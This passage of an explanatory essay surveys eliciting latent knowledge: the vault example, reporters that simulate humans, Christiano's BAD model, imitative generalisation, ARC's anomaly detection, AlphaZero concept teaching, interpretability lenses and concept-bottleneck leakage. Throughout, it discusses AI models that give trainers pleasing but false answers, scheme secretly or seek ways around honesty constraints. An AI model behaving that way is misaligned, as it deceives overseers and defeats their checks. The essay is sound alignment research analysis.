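- **The human simulator** takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe.

They differ only when people would be wrong about what happened:

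| Case | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Label people would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nobody steals it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| Later: a thief takes it and fakes the video | No | Yes | Yes |

Training compares answers with labels, so it does not favour the translator in the first two cases. Mistakes in the labels would favour the simulator. If people labelled 10,000 videos and got 20 wrong, a perfect translator would match 9,980 labels and a perfect simulator would match all 10,000.

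Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of what a model "knows", so they look for clear cases, such as a model that predicts the visible effects of a theft while denying that the theft took place. One researcher proposes a training method, another tries to describe a plausible world in which it fails, and one such world is enough to reject the proposal. They usually assume that the predictor and the person both reason with Bayesian networks, which are sets of variables linked by probabilities. Real models are messier, but Christiano and colleagues see no reason why that would make honest reporting easier.

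### M, M* and BAD

Christiano described nearly the same choice in 2020, when he introduced the idea of inaccessible information. There, M is a model that answers only questions people can check, such as what Alice will say next. M* uses everything in M and adds the machinery needed to explain what Alice is thinking. BAD is a model that answers any question x with whatever will please its trainers:

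BAD(x) = the answer y that minimises L(x, y),

where L(x, y) is the penalty the trainers would give to answer y. In effect, BAD replaces "Is Alice happy?" with "Which answer to that question would my trainers like best?"

The trainers know what penalties they give, so M can learn to predict them. Training only has to add the substitution to turn M into BAD, but to turn M into M*, it has to add a way of translating M's representation of Alice into words, which may be much more complicated.

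Trainers can rule out M on its own because it doesn't automatically produce a believable account of Alice's feelings. BAD is harder to rule out, especially if the model is strong. A weak model may misjudge what its trainers want, so M* could outscore BAD. Once a model understands its trainers well, BAD should score at least as well as M* on any test they give.

In the vault example, M corresponds to the predictor and M* to the direct translator. BAD is slightly more general than the human simulator, because it gives whatever answer passes the trainers' checks, even if that differs from what a person would believe after watching the video. If trainers began comparing answers across many videos, they might detect a simple human simulator, but BAD would give answers that pass the new check too. A model can follow either policy without planning to deceive people, since it only needs a rule that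 scores well.

### Why a better-informed overseer may not be enough

An obvious response is to have an amplified team label the videos, because it would understand more of them than one person could. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that amplification works and the assistants are honest. The team could then label much more sophisticated attempts at theft, and a reporter that simulated an unaided person would get those cases wrong.

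But a reporter could simulate the team instead. It would be right wherever the team could work out the truth, and would fail if the vault's AI used something the team didn't know, such as an obscure property of transistors that corrupts the camera's memory.

The team could try to learn about transistors too, but people learn by considering hypotheses and doing experiments, while the predictor learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. The two methods may not be able to acquire the same knowledge with the same resources. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Training a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does might cost much more than training a stronger version of AlphaFold. Even if a team eventually caught up with the predictor, it might still be too expensive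 to compete.

### A penalty for waiting to see the video

Since more labels may not separate the two reporters, trainers could use differences in how they get their answers. The human simulator needs the finished video, which is the last thing the predictor computes. The direct translator can use information about the diamond that the predictor computed earlier. Trainers could therefore penalise a reporter for the computation needed to produce the activations it reads. They would also have to penalise the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could read only the original inputs and repeat the predictor's computation itself.

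Suppose the predictor works through an hour of events in order, using one unit of computation for each minute. A thief covers the camera's view with a picture and takes the diamond at minute 10. The picture may tear at minute 50 and reveal the theft. After ten units, the direct translator can say that the diamond is gone. The human simulator needs at least 50 units to find out whether people will notice, so the penalty favours the honest answer in this case.

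But a more careful thief might tamper with the camera at minute 5, so well that nobody will ever detect it, and decide at minute 10 whether to take the diamond. At minute 5, it is already certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not that it will be. An honest reporter has to wait until minute 10, while a reporter can stop at minute 5 if it answers "yes" as soon as it can show *either* that the diamond will be safe *or* that people will think so.

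In training, people's beliefs are correct, so this shortcut causes no errors. If it ever saves computation during training, the penalty favours the dishonest reporter. The penalty therefore can't guarantee honesty, though a real network might not learn the shortcut. Christiano and colleagues still thought some combination of computation penalties and consistency checks might work.

### Imitative generalisation

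Another approach is to give people the model's knowledge so that they can answer the hard questions themselves. Christiano proposed this in 2020 as "learning the prior". Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, describes a simplified version. It searches for a description z that people find plausible and that enables them to predict the data. The best description is the one that maximises

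log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z),

where the sum covers every example in the training set. Prior(z) is how probable people consider z in itself, and P(y | x, z) is the probability they would give to label y for input x if they assumed that z was true. Models learn to imitate both kinds of judgment, since people couldn't evaluate every candidate z in person.

In Barnes's example, all the huskies in a set of labelled dog photographs are on snow, but a new set contains huskies on grass. An ordinary network trained on the first set might learn that a husky is a picture with many white pixels at the bottom. People would find it much more plausible that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf.

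Suppose there are 100 husky photographs, and that people using either description would give the correct label a 90% probability each time. Using natural logarithms, both descriptions score 100 × log 0.9, or −10.5, on the data. If people give the description of a wolf-like dog a prior of one in 100 and the description of white pixels a prior of one in a million, adding the log priors brings the totals to −15.1 and −24.4, so the description of the dog scores higher. People use it to label a random sample of the new photographs, and a network learns from those labels to label the rest. The network doesn't have to generalise from snow to grass, because people have already done so.

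Imitative generalisation also avoids a weakness of training a model to write a plausible explanation next to each prediction, as in the imaginary world without Newtonian mechanics. Such a model can predict by one method and explain by another. In imitative generalisation, people use z to make the predictions, so a description that sounds good but contains no useful knowledge will score badly.

However, enough data can outweigh people's sense of what is plausible. If the white pixels let people give each correct label a 99% probability, and the description of the dog still let them give only 90%, the pixels would total −14.8 and the dog −15.1, so the method would choose the pixels. Without this flexibility, the method could never discover that a strange theory was true. But the description that fits the data best may then be one that people find very hard to use.

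### When the description is too large to read

A full description of what a large model has learned might be trillions of words long. In 2020, Christiano proposed that a second model produce any part of it on request, and that amplification or debate find the parts relevant to a given question, so nobody would have to read it all. He preferred a description organised as a tree, with each complicated object broken into slightly simpler ones until a person can read them. Finding such a description would still be difficult, because gradient descent can't adjust text as smoothly as a network's weights. Barnes therefore suggests having people propose descriptions and training a model to imitate their proposals.

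Some knowledge may also be impractical to put into words. Barnes imagines a blind person who has to label dog photographs from written instructions. The instructions would have to explain how to find edges from calculations on individual pixels. The task would be much easier with a neural network whose parts had labels such as "dog ears" and "fluffy coat", since the person could use the part that detects ears without knowing how it worked.

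In this version, z is a network together with its annotations, and people have to judge whether the annotations are true. Someone might label a snow detector "husky", and the label would fit all the training photographs. Because people know what a husky looks like, they could reject the label after seeing that the detector responded to snow and not to ears or fur. They would have much less knowledge to draw on when judging an annotation for a concept they had never had. Whether models can usefully describe their own internals in words is partly an empirical question.

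In the vault example, this could fail even if the search works perfectly. The description that predicts the video best may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". This is an ontology mismatch, in which the model describes the world in terms that don't match the overseer's. People could use the description to predict what the camera will show without knowing which part of it would indicate a theft.

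Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code of a simulation of our universe from the aliens who run it. People could watch the simulation and try to match its parts to familiar things. They might recognise the correct match fairly quickly, even if discovering the code would have taken them thousands of years. But the researchers couldn't describe a procedure for recognising the correct match that would work for every possible description. Without one, people have to train a reporter and hope that it translates.

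Some mismatches between a model's concepts and people's would be fairly tidy. A model might represent atoms where people think of solid objects, or predict society with a theory of how ideas spread that leaves out what individuals want. Christiano and colleagues worry more about messy mismatches, where people wouldn't recognise the model's concepts as abstractions of any kind. They conjectured that language models might already do some of their thinking in ways that have no short explanation.

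In 2020, Christiano thought that learning the prior might solve the problem of inaccessible information. By the end of 2021, he and his colleagues considered ontology mismatch an obstacle even if the method worked as intended. A commenter on *Notes on Learning the Prior* similarly suggests that safety may require something like elicitation, along with a way to restrict the model to knowledge people can interpret.

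### Asking only for plain facts

People may not need to learn the model's concepts, as long as they can find out from it whether someone robbed the vault. Christiano and colleagues call this narrow elicitation, which covers questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer for anyone who knows what happened. It doesn't require the model to explain how the thief defeated the camera.

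People mainly need to know why things look normal. Suppose someone secretly replaces a chair with an identical one. A model that describes the world as physical fields may have no concept of a chair that stays the same over time. Even so, the explanation that the chair looks the same because nobody has touched it would be wrong. The model's representation distinguishes a replaced chair from an untouched one, and people need to know only that the chair wasn't left untouched.

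Narrow elicitation could also guide long-term decisions. People would ask plain questions about possible versions of themselves in the near future, such as whether they had been fed and kept safe, and choose the version they would most trust to make further decisions. That version would choose a successor in the same way, and so on. Later versions could then decide matters that nobody today has the concepts to judge.

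This reduces what the model has to communicate but doesn't solve the translation problem. A human simulator gets the plain question about the diamond wrong just as easily as a difficult one. If the model has no simple equivalent of "diamond", even a plain answer requires a complicated translation.

Plain facts may also leave out harms that people don't know how to ask about. Christiano and colleagues consider tiny machines in someone's brain that influence choices that would otherwise seem random. If the person picked the number 7, narrow elicitation would let the model attribute the choice to chance. They treat such manipulation separately. Their plan for long-term decisions also assumes that AI systems can keep people safe and reasonably happy while gaining resources for them, and that small errors in choosing successors won't add up to a disaster. They point out that people already run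 the risk of such errors adding up, because everyone's choices today affect who they will be tomorrow.

### Motives that need not be human-like

In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that a system could be safe even if unfamiliar concepts shaped its motives. The essay responds to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Carlsmith accepts that extreme optimization for slightly wrong long-term goals could produce a future with almost no value for people. But he thinks developers should aim for systems that follow instructions and reject certain actions, such as resisting shutdown, whatever the long-term results. He expects such motives to tolerate more error.

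He compares an AI that cares about honesty with one that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. The second AI is still safe if schmonesty rules out the same dangerous actions in the situations that AI actually faces. Two honest people may also disagree about unusual cases without either being dangerous. Similarly, an image classifier can label cats reliably with a concept of a cat that isn't quite ours. The difference would matter more if somebody searched for the image with the highest "cat" score.

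A capable system's other goals may lead it to search for the cases where honesty and schmonesty differ. Suppose they differ on one plan in a million. A system that considers 100 plans has about a one-in-10,000 chance of finding such a plan, while one that considers ten million will find about ten. If deception serves its other goals, those plans may be the most attractive ones it finds. This can happen even if the system only uses schmonesty to filter plans and never tries to maximise it.

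Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, known as the "nearest unblocked neighbor". He would also limit the system's options so that it has few ways to seize power. He grants that a motive might apply differently after a system's picture of the world changes, and that it will be harder to predict how unfamiliar motives generalise. He mainly hopes for systems of intermediate ability that could help with alignment research. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with strange motives.

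His argument makes a good case that safety doesn't, in principle, require human concepts. It is less useful to an overseer who has to decide whether a particular system's version of honesty is close enough, because the overseer must either infer this from the system's behaviour or find a way to examine the motive itself.

### Where the theoretical work stands in 2026

In 2021, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that elicitation could be solved in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. According to *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) no longer pursues most of the approaches in the 2021 report. It now tries to find formal explanations of why a neural network behaves as it does.

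The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies this idea to the vault. The predictor normally forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond because the diamond stays where it is. If researchers could identify that reason inside the network, they could check whether it also accounts for a new prediction. If it didn't, they would have grounds for suspicion even if nobody could describe what had happened. People could then find out whether the diamond is still there without translating everything else the predictor has learned.

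A useful explanation of a network has to support accurate predictions about it. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* says ARC currently aims to develop methods that estimate properties of a network's outputs at least as accurately as sampling, which means running the network on many inputs and counting the results. Sampling works poorly for rare events. If a network fails on one input in a million, 10,000 runs have a 99% chance of showing no failures. But if an explanation showed that the network fails exactly when 20 independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one half, a researcher could calculate the failure rate, one in 1,048,576, without running the network.

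People might not have to understand an explanation of a model for it to be useful. 4o4 AI's *Competing with sampling*, a second-hand account of an ARC post, describes explanations that could be as large and incomprehensible as the model itself. An algorithm would use them to estimate what the model will do. People would need to trust the algorithm and understand its estimate, but not to learn the model's concepts. They would still have to define the failure they were worried about in a form the algorithm could use.

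A critical discussion, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, raises the problem of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own. The explanation has to cover scheming even when it makes no difference to the model's performance, but its capacity is too limited to cover everything else that makes no difference. Someone who had returned to ARC replied that the organisation had much clearer answers to most of the questions in 2026 than in 2025, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

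In *Returning to ARC*, the executive director of the Alignment Research Center calls its programme "an ambitious bet" and plans to spend the next six months mainly on finding explanations and using them to detect and correct misalignment. Some of the center's current work is at a much earlier stage, including a public contest to improve its estimates for simple neural networks with random weights. These networks haven't learned anything, so good estimates would show that the mathematics works in a basic case, but not that it can identify a theft represented in a trained predictor's concepts.

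## Whether people can be taught what a model knows

People who trust an algorithm's estimate of what a model will do don't learn the model's concepts by doing so. They could try to learn the concepts instead. A concept is alien only while no human has it, so it stops being alien once someone learns it, and an overseer who has learned it can use it to judge the model's work.

### Microscope AI

Chris Olah expects models' concepts to become alien once the models pass human level, but he has proposed a way for people to learn from such models. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes the proposal, which he calls microscope AI. Developers would train a model to predict some set of data and use interpretability tools to find out what it had learned. People would study the findings and make all the decisions themselves. Applied to Google Translate's network, for example, this approach would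 give people the knowledge of languages that the network uses, instead of only its translations.

The search for sex differences in photographs of the retina worked like this on a small scale. It found features that anyone can now measure without the network. The same researchers found and checked those features, so the check wasn't an independent replication.

Microscope AI is supposed to be safer because the model never acts. Hubinger adds that developers would have to check that the predictor isn't searching for ways to achieve a goal. He doubts that prediction can always be separated from optimization. A model that can answer "What is the best action for this person to take?" is probably searching through possible actions.

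Olah generally accepted that microscope AI was unlikely to be competitive. He expected agents, systems that take actions themselves, to do better by default. He put most of his hopes in other uses of interpretability, such as checking a model for faults before deployment. But he still had some hope for microscope AI, because machine-learning researchers might come to care more about understanding their models, or a leading group of developers might be far enough ahead to rely on it for some time.

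How much a developer would lose depends on how many decisions people have to make. Hubinger thinks microscope AI could do well if advanced AI is used mainly to make a small number of important decisions, because having a person make each one would be fairly cheap. That would suit a city that plans a transit system every 20 years, but not a firm that places thousands of bets a day, unless its staff can write what they have learned into an ordinary program. Hubinger expects that developers could train powerful predictors competitively, but he leaves open how expensive it would be to extract what those predictors had learned.

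The amount to learn may also be a problem. Olah thinks researchers could in principle translate a whole network into code that people can understand, but the result might be as large as the Linux kernel, an operating system core with tens of millions of lines of code. Even if people could understand every part of such a program, a decision that used thousands of parts at once might be too much for any one person to follow.

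### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Kim (2023), in *Alignment and Interpretability*, lists three problems in teaching people superhuman knowledge. The teacher has to know that the machine is ahead of people, find the people who already know the most, and check that they have learned something new. All three are fairly easy in chess. Ratings show that the best programs are ahead of people, tournaments identify the best players, and a teacher can test those players on new positions.

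*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people don't have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. A journal published the study as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

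AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. The researchers started from positions where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves, because these were likely to involve knowledge that AlphaZero acquired late in training. They then compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with others that it had considered and rejected. Let zₜ⁺ be the network's activations at step t of the preferred continuation, and zₜ⁻ its activations at the same step of a rejected one. The researchers looked for a list of weights v that gives the preferred continuation a higher score throughout:

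v · zₜ⁺ > v · zₜ⁻ at every step t.

The researchers favoured lists of weights that were mostly zero, to keep out irrelevant information. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are only three activations, and that at some step the preferred continuation produces (2, 5, 1) and the rejected one produces (2, 3, 4). The weights (0, 1, 0) give scores of 5 and 3, so the second activation is enough to tell them apart. If the same weights also work for other positions, those positions may involve the same idea. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

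This produced far more candidates than anyone could teach, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice.

**Teachability.** For each candidate concept, they found positions that exemplified it and chose as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the others. Students improved faster when trained on examples of the concept than on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

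**Novelty.** They also ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network. At one layer, the activations for AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and those for grandmasters' games in 7,857. A concept counted as novel if directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its weights better than the same number of directions from grandmasters' games. This test removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

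Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both. The novelty filter is only a rough test of whether people lack a concept, because it depends on which positions grandmasters reach. A grandmaster could know how to handle a type of position that almost never comes up in human games.

One of the concepts involves an early bishop move. In the test position, the grandmaster moved the bishop to e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. That pawn move leaves Black's king slightly weaker. In one continuation, White can then gain a lasting advantage by giving up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six. The same sacrifice loses if Black has not made the pawn move.

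Chess players already know each part of this plan. Schut and colleagues think the novelty is in how AlphaZero combines the parts and when it uses them. They acknowledge that it isn't obvious what this position has in common with others that show the concept, or how to describe the concept without oversimplifying it.

The four grandmasters had all held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. They first solved puzzles without help. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but no explanation or name for the concept. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

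| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four players improved. Together they solved 13 puzzles before the lesson and 24 afterwards, a rise from a quarter to a little under half. (The last score in the table may be a misprint, because the paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6%, which fits 7 of 16.) Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. For the concept with the bishop move, the grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two afterwards.

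Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. If each concept counts as one observation, these results imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be unlikely to come from chance alone, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the published standard error implies.

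A bigger problem is that the paper describes no control group for the grandmasters, although some of the AI students studied random positions as a control. Another group of players could have studied unrelated AlphaZero positions between the two tests. Without that comparison, it's hard to know whether the grandmasters learned particular concepts or just learned to look for the sort of strange move AlphaZero tends to play. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think elite players are less susceptible to it because they already look for non-obvious ideas. They also call the study a proof of concept because it had so few participants. Only one grandmaster studied each concept, so a failure could be due to either the concept or the player.

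Kim, who worked on the study, considers the improvement remarkable because coaches can spend weeks, months or even years teaching players at this level one new thing. This is encouraging about AlphaZero's examples, but it also suggests that human learning can be slow in general. If people learn a model's concepts that slowly, developers may replace the model before people finish learning them.

### How Go changed after AlphaGo

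Go provides evidence from far more people. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that Ke Jie, then the world's top player, said after losing to AlphaGo in 2017 that computers had shown humans to be "completely wrong" about tactics they had refined for thousands of years. This gave players a strong reason to learn what the programs were doing differently.

Go players seem to have learned something from AI programs. *Computers and chess masters* summarises research by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of players' moves had been fairly stable until they got access to a free program like AlphaGo. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and in less than two years it levelled off at about two percentage points above its old level. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

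A natural experiment helps to rule out the many other things that could have changed at the same time. Shin and colleagues found that players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, didn't improve significantly, while their peers did. The army players may have improved without the study detecting it, but the difference between the groups is better evidence than the chess study provides that the lessons themselves mattered.

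Players may have been memorising moves. Researchers have replayed 300 years of human games and checked how often an algorithm similar to AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, would choose the same moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that agreement rose steeply from 2017, and suggests that people may be copying the machine's solutions. Copying would be enough to improve an opening, where the same positions recur. But Shin and colleagues also found more novelty in human play, which they associated with better moves. That is hard to explain if players only memorised the program's moves.

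Whatever they have learned, human go players are still far weaker than AlphaGo Zero. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that AlphaGo Zero has an Elo rating of 5,185 and that no person has exceeded 3,900. If the usual formula holds across so large a gap, a player rated 3,900 would be expected to win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

The players also learned from the programs' moves and evaluations, without looking inside the networks. They could try a new idea and soon see whether it worked. An overseer who has to wait years for results would depend much more on someone explaining the idea.

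### New words for machine concepts

In AlphaZero's lessons, the grandmasters saw only moves, with no explanation in words. But an overseer usually needs words to ask questions about a model's work and discuss it with others. Schut and colleagues point out that any description of a new concept in existing words will resemble existing concepts, so a truly new concept may need its own word.

Kim's example is the Korean word *jeong*. She describes it as a bit more than liking and less than love, never romantic, and always slow to develop. That description gives English speakers a rough idea, but she thinks they would have to learn a lot about Korean culture to understand the word properly. People and machines have even less in common than people from two cultures, so she expects that more words like this will be needed.

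In 2025, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Kim proposed coining words for concepts that people want to teach models, and for machine concepts that people need to learn. To add a word, they give a language model a new vocabulary entry and a set of examples that show the concept. They then train the list of numbers that represents the word and leave the rest of the model unchanged. In their first demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of the model's answers and another made the answers more varied.

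In follow-up experiments later that year, the researchers tried new words for concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers, and asked the model to explain each one in ordinary language. They tested an explanation by putting it into the prompt in place of the word. If the model behaved as it had with the word, the explanation had captured at least some of what the word did. They also found "machine-only synonyms", ordinary words that seem unrelated to the concept but affect the model's behaviour similarly.

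The substitution test is useful because it doesn't rely on whether an explanation sounds right. But the synonyms show that an explanation can pass the test and still mislead people. If a model responds to an unrelated word as if it meant "brief", putting that word into a prompt will produce brief answers, but anyone who reads the word as an explanation will learn nothing.

These experiments also started from concepts people already had, such as flattery, so the researchers could collect examples. For an alien concept, they would first have to find examples another way, perhaps with a search like the one through AlphaZero's activations. Each new word covers only one concept, so the experiments don't measure how much of a model's thinking a larger vocabulary could express.

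### Models that describe activations

Another approach is to train a language model to interpret a second model's activations. The interpreter receives the activations and a question, such as "What is the model thinking about?", and answers in words. It is trained on activations for which the trainers already know a correct answer, for instance because they know which text produced them. People can then ask it any question, so in principle it could describe far more than a fixed list of concepts.

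Researchers can test an interpreter by training a fact or tendency into the model it interprets, then checking whether the interpreter can report it using activations from text that doesn't mention it. In tests of this kind published in 2025, interpreters called Activation Oracles recovered the planted information even though they had never trained on activations from models altered in this way.

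This is good evidence that an interpreter can go beyond repeating the text. But the researchers could check its answers only because they had planted the secret themselves, in terms they understood. When the interpreter describes something nobody planted, a fluent answer may be a translation of the activations or a guess at what a person would find plausible. This is the same ambiguity as between the direct translator and the human simulator. An interpreter that has learned to answer in human words will do so even when the activations contain an alien concept, and may give no sign that the words don't fit.

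### The words a model is ready to use

The Jacobian lens reads words from a model without training an interpreter. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced it in a study of Anthropic's Claude models. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the final layer at the current token (a word or part of a word) and at later ones, then averaged the effects over 1,000 pieces of text. The average is a table of numbers, J. If h is the model's activations at that layer, J × h estimates what they tend to contribute to the final layer. The model uses its final layer to score every token in its vocabulary, and applying the same scoring to J × h gives a ranked list. The top of the list shows what the activations dispose the model to say, now or later.

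In one test, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about an old painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The model wrote only about the painting, but at successive layers the lens picked up "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven". In another case, the lens showed the model recognising a protein's biological function from its raw sequence. This shows that the lens can find conclusions that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer, though a biologist wouldn't learn anything new from this one, since the function already has a name.

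Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the words describe what the patterns do in the model. They prompted the model to think of a sport, and the lens showed "soccer". When they replaced the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby" and left the rest of the state unchanged, the model's answer was rugby. This shows that the pattern affects the model's answer as its label predicts, but the pattern may not include everything a person means by "rugby".

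The lens accounts for only a small part of what happens inside the model. At most about 25 of its patterns were meaningfully active at once, and together they never explained more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. The researchers also split the model's representation of each of several concepts into a part the lens patterns could express and a remainder. The first part typically contained 6–7% of the variation. But when they swapped one concept for another using only this part, the new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they used only the remainder.

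A small share of the variation can therefore have a large effect on what a model reports, but the rest can matter too. With the lens patterns suppressed, the model could still write fluently and make many simple inferences, though it struggled with more complex reasoning. In one case, the model used a distinction without putting it into a form it could report. When the researchers asked it to continue a passage that called for an adjective, it supplied one, but the word "adjective" didn't appear in the lens. The word appeared only when they asked which part of speech came next.

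In this case, the distinction was familiar, so the 90% or more of the variation that the lens leaves out isn't a measure of alien concepts. Much of it may be grammar and other routine processing. The lens can't show how much, because it only ranks words already in the model's vocabulary. If the model had a concept like *jeong* but no word for it, the lens might list "friend", "family" and "love". A reader could then mistake the model's single, distinct concept for a mixture of three familiar ones. A concept that shapes the model's decisions but never makes any particular word more likely might not show up at all.

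Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens captures the model's reportable concepts only approximately. It misses many concepts that take more than one token to name, though they suggest extensions to address this, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The main evidence also comes from a company's research on its own models. *J-Space*, an outside write-up, reproduces a small example on an open model, which checks the technique but not the broader claims about Claude.

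### Concepts that never reach the lesson

The concepts that people have learned from models are a selected sample of what the models know. Schut and colleagues looked only for concepts that a short list of weights could represent, and kept only those that another AI could learn from examples. They acknowledge that some concepts may not take the form of a short list of weights, and that a plan may depend on several concepts at once. The success of the lessons that followed is no evidence of whether people could learn the excluded concepts.

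The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts, but this doesn't show that people can't learn them. Many were probably familiar ideas, or patterns that applied to a single position, and the filter tested them only on earlier versions of AlphaZero. Those versions may be able to learn things from AlphaZero that no person could. People did fail to learn some of the concepts that passed. Five of the 13 brought no improvement, and Kim said there were some concepts that none of the experts learned. The grandmasters had a fixed amount of time and couldn't try out their own moves against AlphaZero's replies, so more time and practice might have helped.

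A high success rate in teaching a model's concepts can hide how little people have learned. Suppose a model uses 1,000 concepts that people lack, researchers isolate 50 of them, and people learn 40. The success rate is 80%, but people have learned only 4% of the concepts. Those 40 could still be enough to compete with the model if they provide most of its advantage. But an overseer who has to approve a transit plan needs the particular concepts that the plan depends on, and these may be among the 960 that people haven't learned.

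Researchers could instead measure how much a lesson narrows the gap between people and the model. In Go, the gap is still enormous, partly because the programs can search far more positions than a person can. A fairer test would match well-taught players against the network with its search switched off.

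## What it costs to keep a model's computation readable

People can learn a model's concepts, as the grandmasters did, only after developers have finished the model, and they miss most of what it knows. Developers could instead build models that people can read from the start, and accept weaker performance or pay for more computing to make up for it. This loss or expense is the legibility cost. So far, it has been far higher for readable internals than for readable reasoning.

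### How much is too much

In the 2018 exchange published by MIRI, Yudkowsky was willing to consider a slowdown of about 20 to one, and Christiano one of less than ten to one. These figures give a standard for judging how much keeping a model's computation readable slows a project down. Yudkowsky ruled out a slowdown of a million to one because he didn't think any project could get that far ahead of its rivals. That figure came from one of Christiano's ideas, which, as Yudkowsky understood it, was to train a million predictors in the hope that at least one would be honest, and test them against reality wherever their predictions differed. Christiano replied that there were versions that needed less computation.

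Yudkowsky also thought that development would take a careful team longer, very plausibly two years longer, because the team would have to solve problems that a careless one could ignore.

These limits are two people's judgments, and they depend on how far ahead the careful developer is. If the computing power that developers can afford doubles every six months, a method that needs ten times as much computing as rival methods would set a developer back about 20 months. Needing 20 times as much would set it back about 26 months, and a thousand times as much, about five years. A developer with a two-year lead could therefore stay ahead only with the first of these methods.

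### Concept bottlenecks

The most literal way to restrict a network to human concepts is to use a concept bottleneck model, which *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes as two networks in a row. A concept network takes an input, such as a photograph of a bird, and estimates whether each concept on a fixed list is present, such as a hooked beak, a red wing or webbed feet. A label network then predicts the species from those estimates alone. If the concept network wrongly detects a red wing because of a shadow, people can correct that estimate and see how the prediction changes.

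The regression on 42 named properties of the retina is similar, since nothing outside the list can affect its answer. The same restriction can make such models less accurate, because they can't use an important distinction that isn't on the list. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that the choice of concepts limits how far a better design can improve the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

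In practice, distinctions that aren't on the concept list often still reach the label network. The concept network usually gives each concept a probability rather than a yes or no. Suppose two species both have red wings, but the network tends to give "red wing" a probability of 0.93 for one species and 0.97 for the other. The label network can learn to tell them apart from this difference, even though their wings are equally red. Researchers call this leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) explains that people can then no longer read the number as the probability that the concept is present.

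Twenty yes-or-no answers carry at most 20 bits, but 20 probabilities with three decimal places can carry almost 200, which leaves room for a lot of leakage. Forcing the concept network to answer yes or no reduces leakage without eliminating it, because the pattern of its mistakes can still carry information. Developers can also train the label network on concept labels that people supplied, so that it never learns to rely on the concept network's quirks. Training both networks together directly rewards the concept network for passing on whatever improves the final answer.

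*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a formal test for one kind of leakage. Let C be the true value of a concept, Ĉ the network's representation of it, and Y the correct label. The representation leaks information about the task if

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In the example, knowing that a bird has red wings doesn't help anyone choose between the two species, but the network's number for "red wing" does. Some designs also include a bypass, which gives the label network information about the input that never went through the named concepts.

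A bottleneck model can therefore be accurate without showing that human concepts are sufficient for the task. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves this for an extreme case. Suppose a network represents each picture with 512 numbers, and a linear rule can separate the classes. If developers replace the named concepts with about 512 or more random directions, the classes will very probably still be separable, because the scores along those directions preserve the original information in scrambled form. Developers could then give each direction a familiar name without making the model less accurate. The paper proposes spreading the concepts over a tree of smaller decisions, so that each decision uses too few concepts to recover all the original information.

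Leakage is a particular problem if the missing distinction is an alien concept, because the model would still use the concept but anyone inspecting the middle layer would see only ordinary names.

### Weight-sparse transformers

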